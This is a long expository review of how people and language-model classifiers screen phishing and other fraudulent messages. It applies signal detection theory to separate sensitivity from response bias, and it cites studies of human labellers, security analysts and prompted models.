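# Human and language-model screening of fraudulent messages: accuracy, error patterns and the case for pairing them

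## The screening task and who performs it

A fraudulent message is meant to trick the recipient into giving up money, access or information. Many come by email, and others come as texts, phone calls or messages on social media and dating apps. A monitor is the person or software that decides whether to block each message, flag it or let it through. For most of the history of email, the monitors were automatic filters, and recipients had to spot the fraud that got through. More recently, researchers and security companies have begun using large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge whether messages are malicious.

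### Kinds of fraudulent message

Researchers have studied phishing more than any other kind of fraudulent message. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions, most of which describe a sender who uses a deceptive email or website to obtain sensitive data such as bank account numbers. In *SoK*, a survey of phishing written by language models, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) analyse a typical example: "Your Paypall account has been suspended; please verify it within 30 minutes." The suspended account and the misspelt brand are the pretext. Verifying is the action the sender wants, the deadline adds pressure, and a link lets the victim comply. The same method works by text message ("smishing"), phone call ("vishing") or QR code ("quishing").

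Some scam texts try to get money directly, without stealing data first. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, describes scams that begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and end with victims moving their savings to "protect" the money.

Spear phishing targets a particular person or group, and the sender does some research first. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) built a mild version for an experiment in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*. They asked 112 recruits at a university which brands they bought from, then chose a Starbucks offer for the emails because recruits often named Starbucks and a new branch had just opened near campus. In business email compromise, which is narrower still, the fraudster takes over an email account or phone number and uses it to get a company to transfer funds. The message may contain no link or attachment, only a plausible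 request to pay an invoice into a new account.

Romance and investment scams develop over a long conversation. In the cryptocurrency version, the scammer makes contact by text, social media, advertisement or dating app and quickly moves the chat to a messaging platform. Victims then see fake profits on a fake trading site, and when they try to withdraw their money, the scammer charges them invented taxes and fees. The opening text may be only a greeting, so a reviewer who sees nothing else has very little evidence to judge. Most screening research covers single emails, and its results apply only partly to these slower frauds.

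People who complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported losing $17.7 billion to online fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Phishing and spoofing drew more complaints than any other crime, 191,561, but the losses came to only $216 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise drew 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses, or about $123,000 per complaint. Some of that gap probably exists because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a phishing email that led to a fraudulent wire transfer may well be recorded under the transfer.

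### The people who judge messages

Studies that compare "humans" with models draw on people doing quite different jobs.

Recipients read mail for other reasons and usually decide in passing whether to click. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of a Californian health system through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. The share who failed by clicking the link ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy, and 56% of employees clicked at least once. These figures measure behaviour, so an employee who never opened the email counts the same as one who recognised it as fraudulent. The researchers scored no legitimate mail, so their data cannot show how often staff distrusted genuine messages.

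People who label emails in a study know to look for fraud and have no other task, unlike people reading their inboxes. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, recruited 30 people online, gave them a short training module on warning signs, and had them sort emails from a fictitious energy company, about half of them phishing. The task took a little over an hour on average. On the 146 emails kept for analysis, participants were right 82.1% of the time. They missed 25.3% of the phishing emails and flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. Each additional warning sign, such as a link, an urgent tone or an outside sender, made phishing easier to catch but also made legitimate emails easier to mistake for phishing.

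Security analysts screen mail that colleagues have already reported as suspicious, and they have far more information than the recipient did. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft trial of the company's own product, 167 professional analysts received a folder for each email with screenshots, the raw message, a list of its links, pictures of the linked pages and disarmed attachments. Only about 12% of the emails in a random sample of real reports were malicious. Analysts working without the product caught 79% of the malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. Comparing these results with those of the Nebulon participants, who had little or no professional background, would be unfair to the analysts, because the legitimate mail in their queue had already struck somebody as odd.

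Researchers have mixed these jobs up. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) plots a human "detection rate", meaning the share of people who did not press a link, in the same chart as language models' verdicts on whether an email had suspicious intent. Heiding and colleagues had made the same comparison a year earlier. Their human subjects expected marketing emails, while their models answered direct questions about the email's intent and how suspicious it was. This kind of measure counts a student who ignores a Starbucks coupon because she doesn't drink coffee as a successful detection, even though she detected nothing.

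### Conventional filters and language-model classifiers

A conventional filter relies on features its designers chose in advance or on patterns a statistical model learned from labelled mail. The first stage of *CyberCane* (2026), a research system, uses rules. Each rule checks something in the headers (the technical record of where a message came from), the body or the links, and carries a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The filter adds up the weights of the rules an email triggers. It classes the email as benign if the total is below 2, sends it to review if the total is 2 to 4, and classes it as phishing if the total is 5 or more. Suppose a failed check on the sender's identity weighs 3 and urgent wording weighs 1. An email with both faults scores 4 and goes to review, but if it also had a suspicious link, it would be classed as phishing.

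Winokur and colleagues built the statistical sort by turning each Nebulon email into word frequencies and a list of yes-or-no cues, then training standard classifiers on these. The best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), classified 96.5% of emails correctly, well above the human participants' accuracy. But its training and test emails came from the same source, and the researchers had produced all of them with ChatGPT and then edited them. The score is therefore probably higher than it would be on real mail, which is messier.

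Organisations usually run several such checks in sequence. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a company that gave employees a button for reporting suspicious mail. A second automatic system then examined the reported messages. It followed links and used more aggressive settings than the inbox filter, because false alarms mattered less at that stage.

*LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that filters relying on metadata still miss some emails that an experienced user could recognise as phishing just by reading them. Language models could help catch these emails. A language-model classifier is a general language model that developers have prompted, or fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples), to return a verdict or a suspicion score for a message. Prompting requires no further training. The developer writes an instruction, pastes in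 the message and reads the answer.

Developers give screening models different inputs. Some supply the full text, and others add headers and links. Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, gave three language models the sender's address, the subject line, flags for a link and an attachment, an urgency score, a count of spelling errors and the length in words, but not the body of the email. Even when a model receives the body, its text may differ from what the recipient sees. Phishing emails routinely contain invisible passages that senders plant to evade detection, and a classifier that receives the raw message receives those passages too. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), which draws on 3.8 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, had to remove these passages to isolate the text a victim sees.

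The instruction also matters, since it can contain a whole screening policy. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tests several prompts that cast the model as an email security assistant. One tells the model to compare the domains of the sender's address and the link, and to treat a mismatch as a strong sign of phishing. Another tells it to block any email it is uncertain about, and includes the sentence "A missed phishing email is worse than a false positive."

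Malik and colleagues asked for a label (phishing or legitimate), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason, which is a fairly typical set of outputs. Their script combined the label and confidence into a phishing probability, so that "legitimate" with confidence 0.9 became 0.1. If the script could not find a confidence in the answer, it filled in 0.5. The probability is more informative than the label alone. In sample outputs from *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025), the classifier marked a demand for immediate action as phishing with confidence 0.98, and a genuine security alert as phishing with confidence 0.59. Anyone who acted only on the labels would treat the two messages alike. The reason helps a human reviewer see what the classifier may have responded to, but a plausible reason can accompany a wrong label.

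### Four outcomes and four rates

A verdict has four possible outcomes. If the message is fraudulent, flagging it is a hit and passing it is a miss. If the message is legitimate, flagging it is a false alarm and passing it is a correct rejection. The table gives invented counts for two reviewers who judge the same 1,000 messages, 100 of them fraudulent.

| Outcome | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
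| Hits (fraudulent, flagged) | 50 | 90 |
| Misses (fraudulent, passed) | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms (legitimate, flagged) | 10 | 50 |
| Correct rejections (legitimate, passed) | 890 | 850 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. A's accuracy is (50 + 890) / 1,000, or 94%, and B's is (90 + 850) / 1,000, also 94%.

The hit rate, often called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of fraudulent messages that the reviewer flags: 50 / 100 = 50% for A and 90 / 100 = 90% for B. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of legitimate messages that the reviewer flags: 10 / 900 = 1.1% for A and 50 / 900 = 5.6% for B. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are fraudulent: 50 / 60 = 83% for A and 90 / 140 = 64% for B.

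The two reviewers make 60 mistakes each and have identical accuracy, but their mistakes affect an office differently. A lets half of the fraud reach the inbox, while B stops most of it but also blocks 50 legitimate messages. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here, since a reviewer who passed every message unread would score 90%. None of the four rates alone shows whether B is better at telling fraud from legitimate mail or just quicker to suspect fraud. Signal detection theory measures these separately, as sensitivity and threshold.

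Published results can be this lopsided. Alongside the language models, Malik and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a structured verdict instead of prose. It classified 79.7% of 1,500 emails correctly, close to the Nebulon participants' 82.1%. But Jev missed only 2% of the phishing and flagged about 38% of the legitimate mail (calculated from its precision), whereas the participants missed 25.3% and flagged 11.2%. The two tests used different emails, and Jev had no message text, so these figures cannot rank the two. They do show that an accuracy of "about 80%" reveals little about which errors a screener makes. Click studies like that of Ho and colleagues reveal even less, because they include no legitimate mail and can fill in only the top two rows of the table.

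Comparisons of people and models have produced mixed results from early on. Heiding and colleagues found in 2023 that language models sometimes detected fraudulent messages better than people did, but were often slightly less accurate. Anyone deciding how to screen messages for fraud therefore needs to know whether models can be relied on, and whether the difference in performance is a reason to use both people and models.

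## Separating the ability to detect fraud from the readiness to suspect it

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from threshold by using both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Psychologists apply it to many kinds of yes-or-no judgement under uncertainty, and researchers have applied it to phishing over the past decade.

### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose we score each message by how suspicious it seems to the reviewer. Scores vary among legitimate messages, because some contain odd links or pushy wording, and among fraudulent ones, because some are well made. If the reviewer has any skill, fraudulent messages score higher on the whole, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer flags every message that scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more legitimate mail. Because the ranges overlap, no threshold avoids both kinds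 of error.

The standard version of the theory assumes that both ranges follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average legitimate message and the average fraudulent message, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the two curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing.

Nobody can observe these curves inside a person, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to work out how far apart they are. The calculation uses a function, z(p), which gives the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Call the reviewer's threshold k. The false-alarm rate is the part of the legitimate curve above k, so k = −z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the part of the fraudulent curve above k, so d′ − k = z(hit rate). Adding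 the two equations gives:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Researchers usually report the threshold as c, its distance from the midpoint between the two curves. That is k − d′/2, which works out as:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

When c is 0, the reviewer misses fraud and flags legitimate mail at equal rates. A reviewer with a positive c leans towards answering "legitimate", and one with a negative c leans towards "fraudulent". The best value of c depends on how rare fraud is and how much harm each kind of error does, so it may not be 0.

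For reviewer A from the previous section, a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1% give a d′ of 2.29 and a c of +1.14. For B, whose overall accuracy was the same, rates of 90% and 5.6% give a d′ of 2.87 and a c of +0.16. B was therefore both more ready to suspect fraud (lower c) and better at recognising it (higher d′). If A had lowered the threshold for suspicion enough to catch 90% of the fraud, A would have flagged about 140 legitimate messages, compared with B's 50.

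### A worked example from the Nebulon emails

The Nebulon emails are a real example of overlapping ranges. Winokur and colleagues marked each of the 146 emails for six cues: a link, an attachment, a generic greeting, urgent language, an outside sender and a request for personal information. They deliberately gave some legitimate emails suspicious features. Most legitimate emails had one or two cues, and most phishing emails had two to four. The table shows how a reviewer who only counted cues would have performed, calculated from the published counts. Results for the 30 human participants are below for comparison.

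| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at two or more cues | 97.1% | 53.2% | 1.81 | −0.99 |
| Flags at three or more cues | 71.0% | 10.4% | 1.81 | +0.35 |
| Flags at four or more cues | 44.9% | 1.3% | 2.10 | +1.18 |
| Human participants | 74.7% | 11.2% | 1.88 | +0.28 |

Raising the threshold from two cues to three changes both rates a great deal and shifts c, but leaves d′ unchanged, as expected when the reviewer is still counting the same cues. The higher d′ at four cues depends on a single legitimate email. If two legitimate emails had carried four cues, d′ would have been 1.82.

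The participants' hit rate of 0.747 and false-alarm rate of 0.112 have z-scores of 0.665 and −1.216. The difference between these scores, d′, is 1.88, and minus half their sum, c, is +0.28. The positive c means that people leaned towards answering "legitimate", despite their training on warning signs. Malik and colleagues tested a model, Jev, on different emails. Its accuracy was nearly the same, but its c was about −0.87, a strong lean towards answering "fraudulent".

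The participants performed almost exactly like the reviewer who flags an email once it has three cues, but they weren't necessarily counting cues. Two reviewers can have the same d′ and c and still misjudge different emails, which makes pairing them attractive.

Each cue-counting rule is a point on an ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. A guessing reviewer's curve is a diagonal line, while a skilled reviewer's curve bows towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is high and false alarms are few. The area under the curve, or AUC, sums up the curve in one number, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every fraudulent message above every legitimate one gives an AUC of 1.

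If the scores of fraudulent and legitimate messages are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a random fraudulent message's score minus a random legitimate message's score has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so d′ = √2 · z(AUC). A d′ of 1.88 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91.

### Signal detection in phishing experiments

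Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019), in *Better Beware*, reanalysed two phishing experiments that they had first reported in 2016 and 2017. After seeing a cartoon about how to spot phishing, participants judged 19 phishing emails and 19 legitimate ones on behalf of a fictional office worker. The detection question was whether the email was phishing, and the behaviour question was what they would do with it, such as click, reply, archive, delete or report it as spam.

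The first experiment had 152 participants from a crowdsourcing site. They caught 56% of the phishing emails and flagged 23% of the legitimate ones, which gives a pooled d′ of 0.89 and a c of +0.29. The second had 98 participants, mostly students and retirees, who caught 59% and flagged 26%, for a d′ of 0.87 and a c of +0.21. Both groups leaned towards answering "legitimate" about as much as the Nebulon participants did, but their sensitivity was less than half as high. The emails were different, so sensitivity may have been lower because they were harder to classify.

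In the 2016 experiments, participants' decisions about what to do with an email differed from their judgments of whether it was phishing. They acted cautiously but were still vulnerable because they were poor at telling phishing from legitimate emails. Participants who expected worse consequences from falling for an email were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. Changing the order of the two questions or telling participants what share of the emails was phishing made little difference. The researchers had to drop an attention check, a message asking readers to mark it as "not phishing", because so many participants found the request suspicious.

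The participants in the second experiment had already agreed to run monitoring software on their home computers, so the researchers could compare their test scores with security problems on those computers. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, found that this group had similar detection ability to the first, and that scores on the task correlated with a questionnaire about security habits. But the scores were unrelated to malicious software, web addresses or files on people's computers. This is weak evidence against the test, because 84 of the 93 users in the later reanalysis had at least one malicious file, which left only nine to compare them with. People who had installed more software were also more likely to have such a file, whatever their skill with email. Still, a d′ from a laboratory task has so far been shown to measure only how well someone sorts those emails,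 not how safe they are at home.

The right remedy depends on whether poor results come from sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c). Training that only makes staff more suspicious will raise the hit rate, so a test without legitimate emails would make them appear more skilled. Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, estimated that correcting people's response bias would bring a greater net benefit than raising their sensitivity.

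All these figures assume that the two curves have the same spread. Suppose instead that fraudulent scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while legitimate scores still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives the same reviewer a d′ of 1.33 with a threshold at 0 and 2.0 with a threshold at 2. The problem cannot be detected from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, because two curves with equal spread can fit any such pair exactly.

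Martin, Dubé and Coovert (2018), in *Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior*, used a simulated inbox containing ordinary phishing and spear phishing to test the assumption that the curves for fraudulent and legitimate emails have equal spread. The equal-spread model fit people's judgements well enough that the more complicated model was unnecessary. More closely targeted emails moved the fraudulent curve nearer to the legitimate one without changing its width, and people judged only 40% of the spear-phishing emails correctly. The model's fit supports using the simple formulas for people, at least in tasks like this one.

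Embrey and Kaivanto (2022), in *Many phish in the C*, also object that signal detection models of phishing use a single value of d′ for all frauds and assume that a person always decides in the same way. Some frauds provoke greed or fear, while others imitate a colleague's routine request so well that the recipient acts without thinking. Embrey and Kaivanto prefer to model several ways of deciding, with the situation and the wording of the message influencing which one a person uses. They also point out that the attacker chooses the mix of frauds. An employee might have a respectable d′ on a varied test set but be almost unable to detect fake requests from the boss, and an attacker who knows this will send those.

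### What pooled figures hide

The d′ of 1.88 for the Nebulon participants pools everyone's answers to every email. Pooling people who have different thresholds makes them look less sensitive than they are. For example, if two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of +1 and the other a c of −1, the first catches 50% of the fraud and flags 2.3% of the legitimate mail, while the second catches 97.7% and flags 50%. Their average rates are 73.9% and 26.1%, which give a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0. Computing d′ and c for each person and then averaging avoids this distortion, but it requires enough emails per person to give stable rates.

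Thresholds seem to differ between people. In Canfield and colleagues' data, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points on phishing and 19 on legitimate mail, but only 11 on all emails together. If the two kinds of accuracy were unrelated, the standard deviation for all emails would be about 14. It is lower because participants who caught more phishing also tended to flag more legitimate mail, as would happen if their thresholds differed.

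Emails differ even more. Between 15% and 85% of Canfield's participants recognised each phishing email, and between 60% and 90% correctly identified almost every legitimate one. Participants were hardly aware of these differences. Their average confidence stayed between 80% and 90% for nearly every email, including those that fooled most of them.

People's lean toward trust or suspicion can even reverse between topics. On Nebulon emails about building access, participants caught 41.7% of the phishing and flagged 13.3% of the legitimate mail (d′ = 0.90, c = +0.66). On surveys and prizes, they caught 88.3% and flagged 22.2% (d′ = 1.96, c = −0.21). People plausibly distrust prize offers and trust messages about door badges. But these figures rest on only five and seven emails, and Winokur and colleagues found no significant overall effect of topic, so the reversal needs testing with more emails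 per topic before it can be treated as a finding.

### Where a language model's evidence comes from

A language-model classifier that returns only "phishing" or "legitimate" has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so the formulas for d′ and c apply to it as they do to a person. An ROC curve requires a graded score for each message. Researchers can get this score from the model's internal probabilities, from a numerical rating in its output, or from repeated runs.

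A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before producing one. If it gives "phishing" 0.60 and "legitimate" 0.15, the log of their ratio, ln(0.60/0.15) = 1.39, can serve as the suspicion score. At 0 the two answers are equally likely, so 0 is the model's natural threshold. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) scored models this way, adding up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer. It left a condition out of the main comparisons if the two answers together received less than 30% of the probability, because the model was then more likely to give some other reply. The method requires access to the probabilities, which commercial providers do not always give.

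It is easier to ask the model how confident it is, as Malik and colleagues did. Its confidence ratings can show an ability to discriminate that is not apparent from its verdicts. In one of Laubrock's pilot tests, four commercial models judged whether people or AI had written short German chat messages. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI under any of five prompts. But the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt (d′ of 0.70 to 1.81), so it could often tell the messages apart and had a very high threshold for labelling one as AI. The ratings of the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUC of only 0.20 to 0.34. Changing its threshold could not have fixed this, because it tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages.

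In repeated sampling, the researcher runs the same prompt many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and uses the share of "phishing" verdicts as the score. Ten runs allow eleven different scores, but if the model nearly always gives the same verdict on a given message, most messages will score 0% or 100% and the extra runs will add little.

When scores have few levels, many messages tie, and counting ties as half tends to lower the AUC. The cue counts from the Nebulon emails take only seven values, and their AUC of 0.878 converts to a d′ of 1.65, although the separate thresholds gave 1.81 or more. A model that answers on a five-point scale may therefore look worse than an equally good one that returns fine-grained probabilities. Human ratings can also lose detail in scoring. In the suspicion test from *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E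 e4 genotype, and lower cognition* (2024), participants rate 40 emails in four steps from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious", but the scoring counts both "possibly suspicious" and "definitely suspicious" as flags. Keeping the four steps apart would give three points on the ROC curve instead of one.

Equal spread is a good enough assumption for people, but it may not hold for models. The Nebulon cue counts, for example, have a standard deviation of 1.05 for phishing and 0.81 for legitimate mail. Researchers can check a model by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at many thresholds. Equal spreads give a straight line with a slope of 1. If the slope is clearly different, the AUC still measures how well the model ranks messages, but the d′ derived from it will give the wrong hit rate at any particular threshold. Anyone who plans to run the model with very few false alarms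 should then measure the hit rate at that setting.

The theory also requires scores to vary. A person may judge the same email differently on different days, but a model gives essentially the same score each time if the researcher reads its probabilities directly. The variation in its scores therefore comes almost entirely from differences between messages. The model's d′ measures how well it separates fraudulent from legitimate messages with that prompt, on the kind of mail the test messages were drawn from.

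The number of messages therefore matters more than the number of judgements. The Nebulon study collected 4,380 judgements, but on only 146 emails. A model that judged each email once and matched the participants' rates would have a d′ of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.4 if the emails were independent. Often they are not, because phishing emails from one campaign resemble each other, and Winokur and colleagues wrote many of theirs in matched pairs. Laubrock dealt with similar dependence by bootstrapping, which meant repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, keeping texts from the same source together, to measure how much d′ varied. The same method would suit phishing campaigns.

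### Testing the theory on language models

If signal detection theory describes language models, researchers should be able to change a model's threshold without changing its sensitivity. Laubrock tested this in November 2026 on six open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant). The models had to classify German texts as written by a person or by an AI. The results are evidence about whether the theory fits language models, but not about how well they screen mail, because the task was not fraud detection and the models were often close to guessing.

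One manipulation swapped the order in which the prompt named the two answers. This moved the response criterion (c) by 0.78 on average and sensitivity (d′) by 0.16, though d′ did not move in a consistent direction. The other manipulation added a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. In 24 of the 72 comparisons, c did not move because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text, whichever prompt it received. In the 14 comparisons where neither prompt produced such one-sided answers, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three.

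So the theory held approximately. The remaining changes in d′ are too large to ignore when two models differ by only a few tenths, so Laubrock averaged over both answer orders and compared models only on identical prompts. The result also means that c depends on both the model and its prompt. A report that a model "leans towards phishing" is incomplete without the prompt, and an instruction to block anything doubtful will probably lower the threshold.

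When the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that a text is AI-written rise sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal reasoner would raise its log-odds for every text by ln 16, or 2.77. Before post-training, the models raised theirs by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six overreacted, with shifts of 3.67 to 10.93. The shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence giving the base rate named the human share first. Part of the overreaction occurs because the post-trained models generally give more extreme log-odds, but most of them also gave the base rate more weight relative to the texts than they had before post-training. The people in the 2016 phishing experiments, by contrast, had barely responded to being told the base rate.

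The post-trained models also departed from the theory in how their scores shifted when they were told how common fraud is. A pure change of threshold is equivalent to adding the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking of the texts unchanged. Before post-training, the shift was nearly the same for every text. After post-training, it varied considerably between texts, and an uneven shift can reorder them. Telling a post-trained model how common fraud is may therefore change its ranking of the texts, not just its caution. Moving the cut-off after the model has scored the texts is safer because it cannot change the ranking.

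Several models had a d′ below zero. After post-training, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on newspaper articles, meaning it rated human articles as more AI-like than AI ones. Yet simple classifiers that Laubrock trained on the models' internal activity separated the same articles well, with a median d′ of 2.66, so the information was present but the models' answers did not use it properly. Showing a model 16 labelled examples before each text often raised d′, which suggests that part of the problem was which features it treated as signs of AI writing. A low d′ on a fraud test could likewise come from treating the wrong features as signs of fraud, rather than from missing the relevant details. Laubrock's one test involving deception, on whether hotel reviews were genuine, was less conclusive, because post-training lowered sensitivity in Gemma 3 4B and raised it in Qwen3 8B.

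## Malicious intent as the thing to be detected

Researchers can count hits and false alarms only if they know which messages were fraudulent. A message is fraudulent because of its sender's purpose, which may leave no trace in the message. Researchers therefore either infer from indirect evidence which messages are fraudulent or write the messages themselves and decide in advance which ones count as fraudulent.

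### What the labels stand for

*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) examines phishing emails that criminals sent from hijacked employee accounts. To label an email, the researchers considered its content, sender and recipients, whether anyone had reported it, and whether the link's domain made sense in context. They also had to rule out training exercises, which can match a real attack word for word. Their main evidence was that the emails came from genuine staff accounts, nearly all of which had sent ordinary mail in the month before. A company would be unlikely to hijack an employee's account for an exercise.

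Many studies count simulated attacks as phishing. Ho and colleagues analysed simulated attacks on a health system's own staff, and the senders did not intend to steal from anyone. In such studies, "phishing" means a message that imitates one from a malicious sender. This definition is adequate for testing how people react, but it means the label can't be used to infer the sender's intent.

The Nebulon emails had no real senders. Participants judged 169 of them, and Winokur and colleagues dropped 23 before analysing the answers, 15 of them phishing. Some of the dropped emails had contradictory cues, and in others the sender and link shown could plausibly have been legitimate. That makes sense in a test of how people read cues, but real inboxes contain many such messages, so the participants' d′ of 1.88 is probably higher than they would achieve on unfiltered mail of the same kind.

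### Malicious, suspicious, unwanted or AI-written

Reviewers can easily mistake three other properties for malicious intent. Each can occur without it, and each can be missing when it is present.

| Property | What settles it | Present, but the sender is honest | Missing, but the sender is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious appearance | How the message strikes a reader | A clumsy but genuine demand for import duty | A real DocuSign notification that leads to a malicious document |
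| Unwanted bulk mail | Whether the recipient agreed to it and how many people got it | A shop's newsletter that the recipient never asked for | A fake invoice written for one accountant |
| AI authorship | How the sender produced the text | A bank notice that a clerk polished with a chatbot | A handwritten plea from a fake relative |

The import-duty text was genuine. In *Thanks FedEx, This is Why we Keep Getting Phished*, the security trainer Troy Hunt describes receiving it while waiting for a 3D printer from abroad. It misspelt "FedEx", gave an amount without a currency and linked to an unfamiliar payment site. Of the more than 4,000 people who voted on it, 87% thought it was dodgy. Hunt agreed, and spent three days trying to find out whether it was. The FedEx website did not mention the duty, and anyone could change the name and amount on the payment page by editing the link. Then an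 email arrived with the same amount. Hunt didn't trust that either, since a fraudster could have had both his phone number and his email address, but the complete invoice for the printer was attached.

The DocuSign case comes from *Phishing Codebook* (2024), whose coders identified nine phishing emails that seemed to have been sent through legitimate services. The lead researcher checked the original files and found that two were real notifications, one from DocuSign and one from the file-sharing service WeTransfer, with genuine domains, sender addresses and certificates. Both probably led to malicious documents. A professional appearance is also an unreliable sign that an email is safe. All the participants in *Falling for Phishing* (2021) said they looked for professionalism in emails, and one trusted a phishing email because it included contact links like those of a reliable company.

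Bulk mail raises a different question, which is whether the recipient agreed to receive it. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam senders, defines spam in its *General Definitions* as unsolicited bulk email and calls it an issue of "consent, not content". Two people can receive the same newsletter, and it is spam only for the one who never signed up. A message can therefore be honest and free of visible flaws and still be spam.

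AI authorship has become a poor clue to fraud. Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere estimated that by April 2025 language models had generated at least 51% of the spam in their dataset, but only 14% of the business email compromise attacks. A filter that treated AI-written text as fraudulent could have missed up to 86% of those attacks while flagging honest senders who use chatbots. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors. Those corrections can make a fraudulent message look less suspicious.

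Models answer differently depending on which property they are asked about. In *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, the journal version of their Starbucks experiment, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues asked four models about each email's intent, how suspicious it was and whether an AI had written it. Claude identified malicious intent in only one of the four phishing emails that GPT-4 had written, but flagged all four when asked how suspicious they were. A model asked for "the intent of the email" may report its apparent purpose, which for a gift-card offer is to give someone a gift card. The suspicion question may also have lowered Claude's threshold, but four emails are far too few to tell. Either way, Claude gave sound advice on claiming a gift card, which was to check that the offer exists on the company's official website.

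### What no reader of the text can do

In 2017 an employee at MacEwan University received an email from someone who claimed to be a construction contractor and wanted to change the account number for payments. The university sent almost $12 million to criminals, and the fraud came out a week later when the real contractor called to ask about the money, according to Piedmont Exedra's *How to trust your instincts to foil cyber attacks* (2021). An honest contractor who had changed banks could have sent the same email.

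Suppose an accounts office receives 100 emails with identical wording about new bank details, 90 from real suppliers and 10 from fraudsters. A reviewer who sees only the text has no basis for treating them differently. Flagging them all catches the 10 frauds but stops 90 honest requests. Passing them all misses every fraud. Flagging half at random catches 5 frauds and stops 45 honest requests on average. In each case the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so sensitivity on these emails is zero, and a more capable reviewer would do no better. Calling the number already on file for each supplier would separate the frauds from the honest requests, and the text is still useful for showing which emails are worth a call.

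The same reasoning gives a limit for a whole stream of mail. For each possible text x, let P(x) be the share of fraudulent messages with that text, Q(x) the share of legitimate messages with it, and a(x) the chance that the reviewer flags it. The hit rate is the sum of a(x)P(x) over all texts, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of a(x)Q(x), so:

hit rate − false-alarm rate = Σ a(x) [P(x) − Q(x)]

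The share of fraud caught minus the share of legitimate mail flagged is largest when the reviewer flags exactly those texts that are more common among fraudulent messages than among legitimate ones. This maximum equals 1 minus the overlap. Each text has one probability among fraudulent messages and another among legitimate ones, and the overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for every text. If the overlap is 0.2, a reviewer who reads only the text cannot catch 95% of the fraud without flagging at least 15% of the legitimate mail.

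Nobody knows the overlap for real mail, but a good classifier's error rates can set an upper limit on it. The best random forest in the Nebulon study missed about 4% of the phishing and flagged about 3% of the legitimate mail, so the overlap there was probably no more than about 7%. The overlap in a real inbox could be much higher, because that classifier also used the sender and a list of cues, and the researchers had already removed emails whose label was in doubt.

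Fraudsters increase the overlap by copying genuine notices, and companies increase it by sending texts like the one from FedEx. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants companies to reduce it by giving customers "clear signposts of authenticity", according to The Independent's *Businesses urged to make customer messages ‘scam-proof’*. A signpost works only if fraudsters can't copy it, which rules out most wording a company could use.

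Information from outside the text helps only if it differs between honest and dishonest senders of the same text. The sender's address often differs, but in the DocuSign and hijacked-account cases it is the same, so the reviewer has to follow the link or contact the supposed sender.

### Who holds which information

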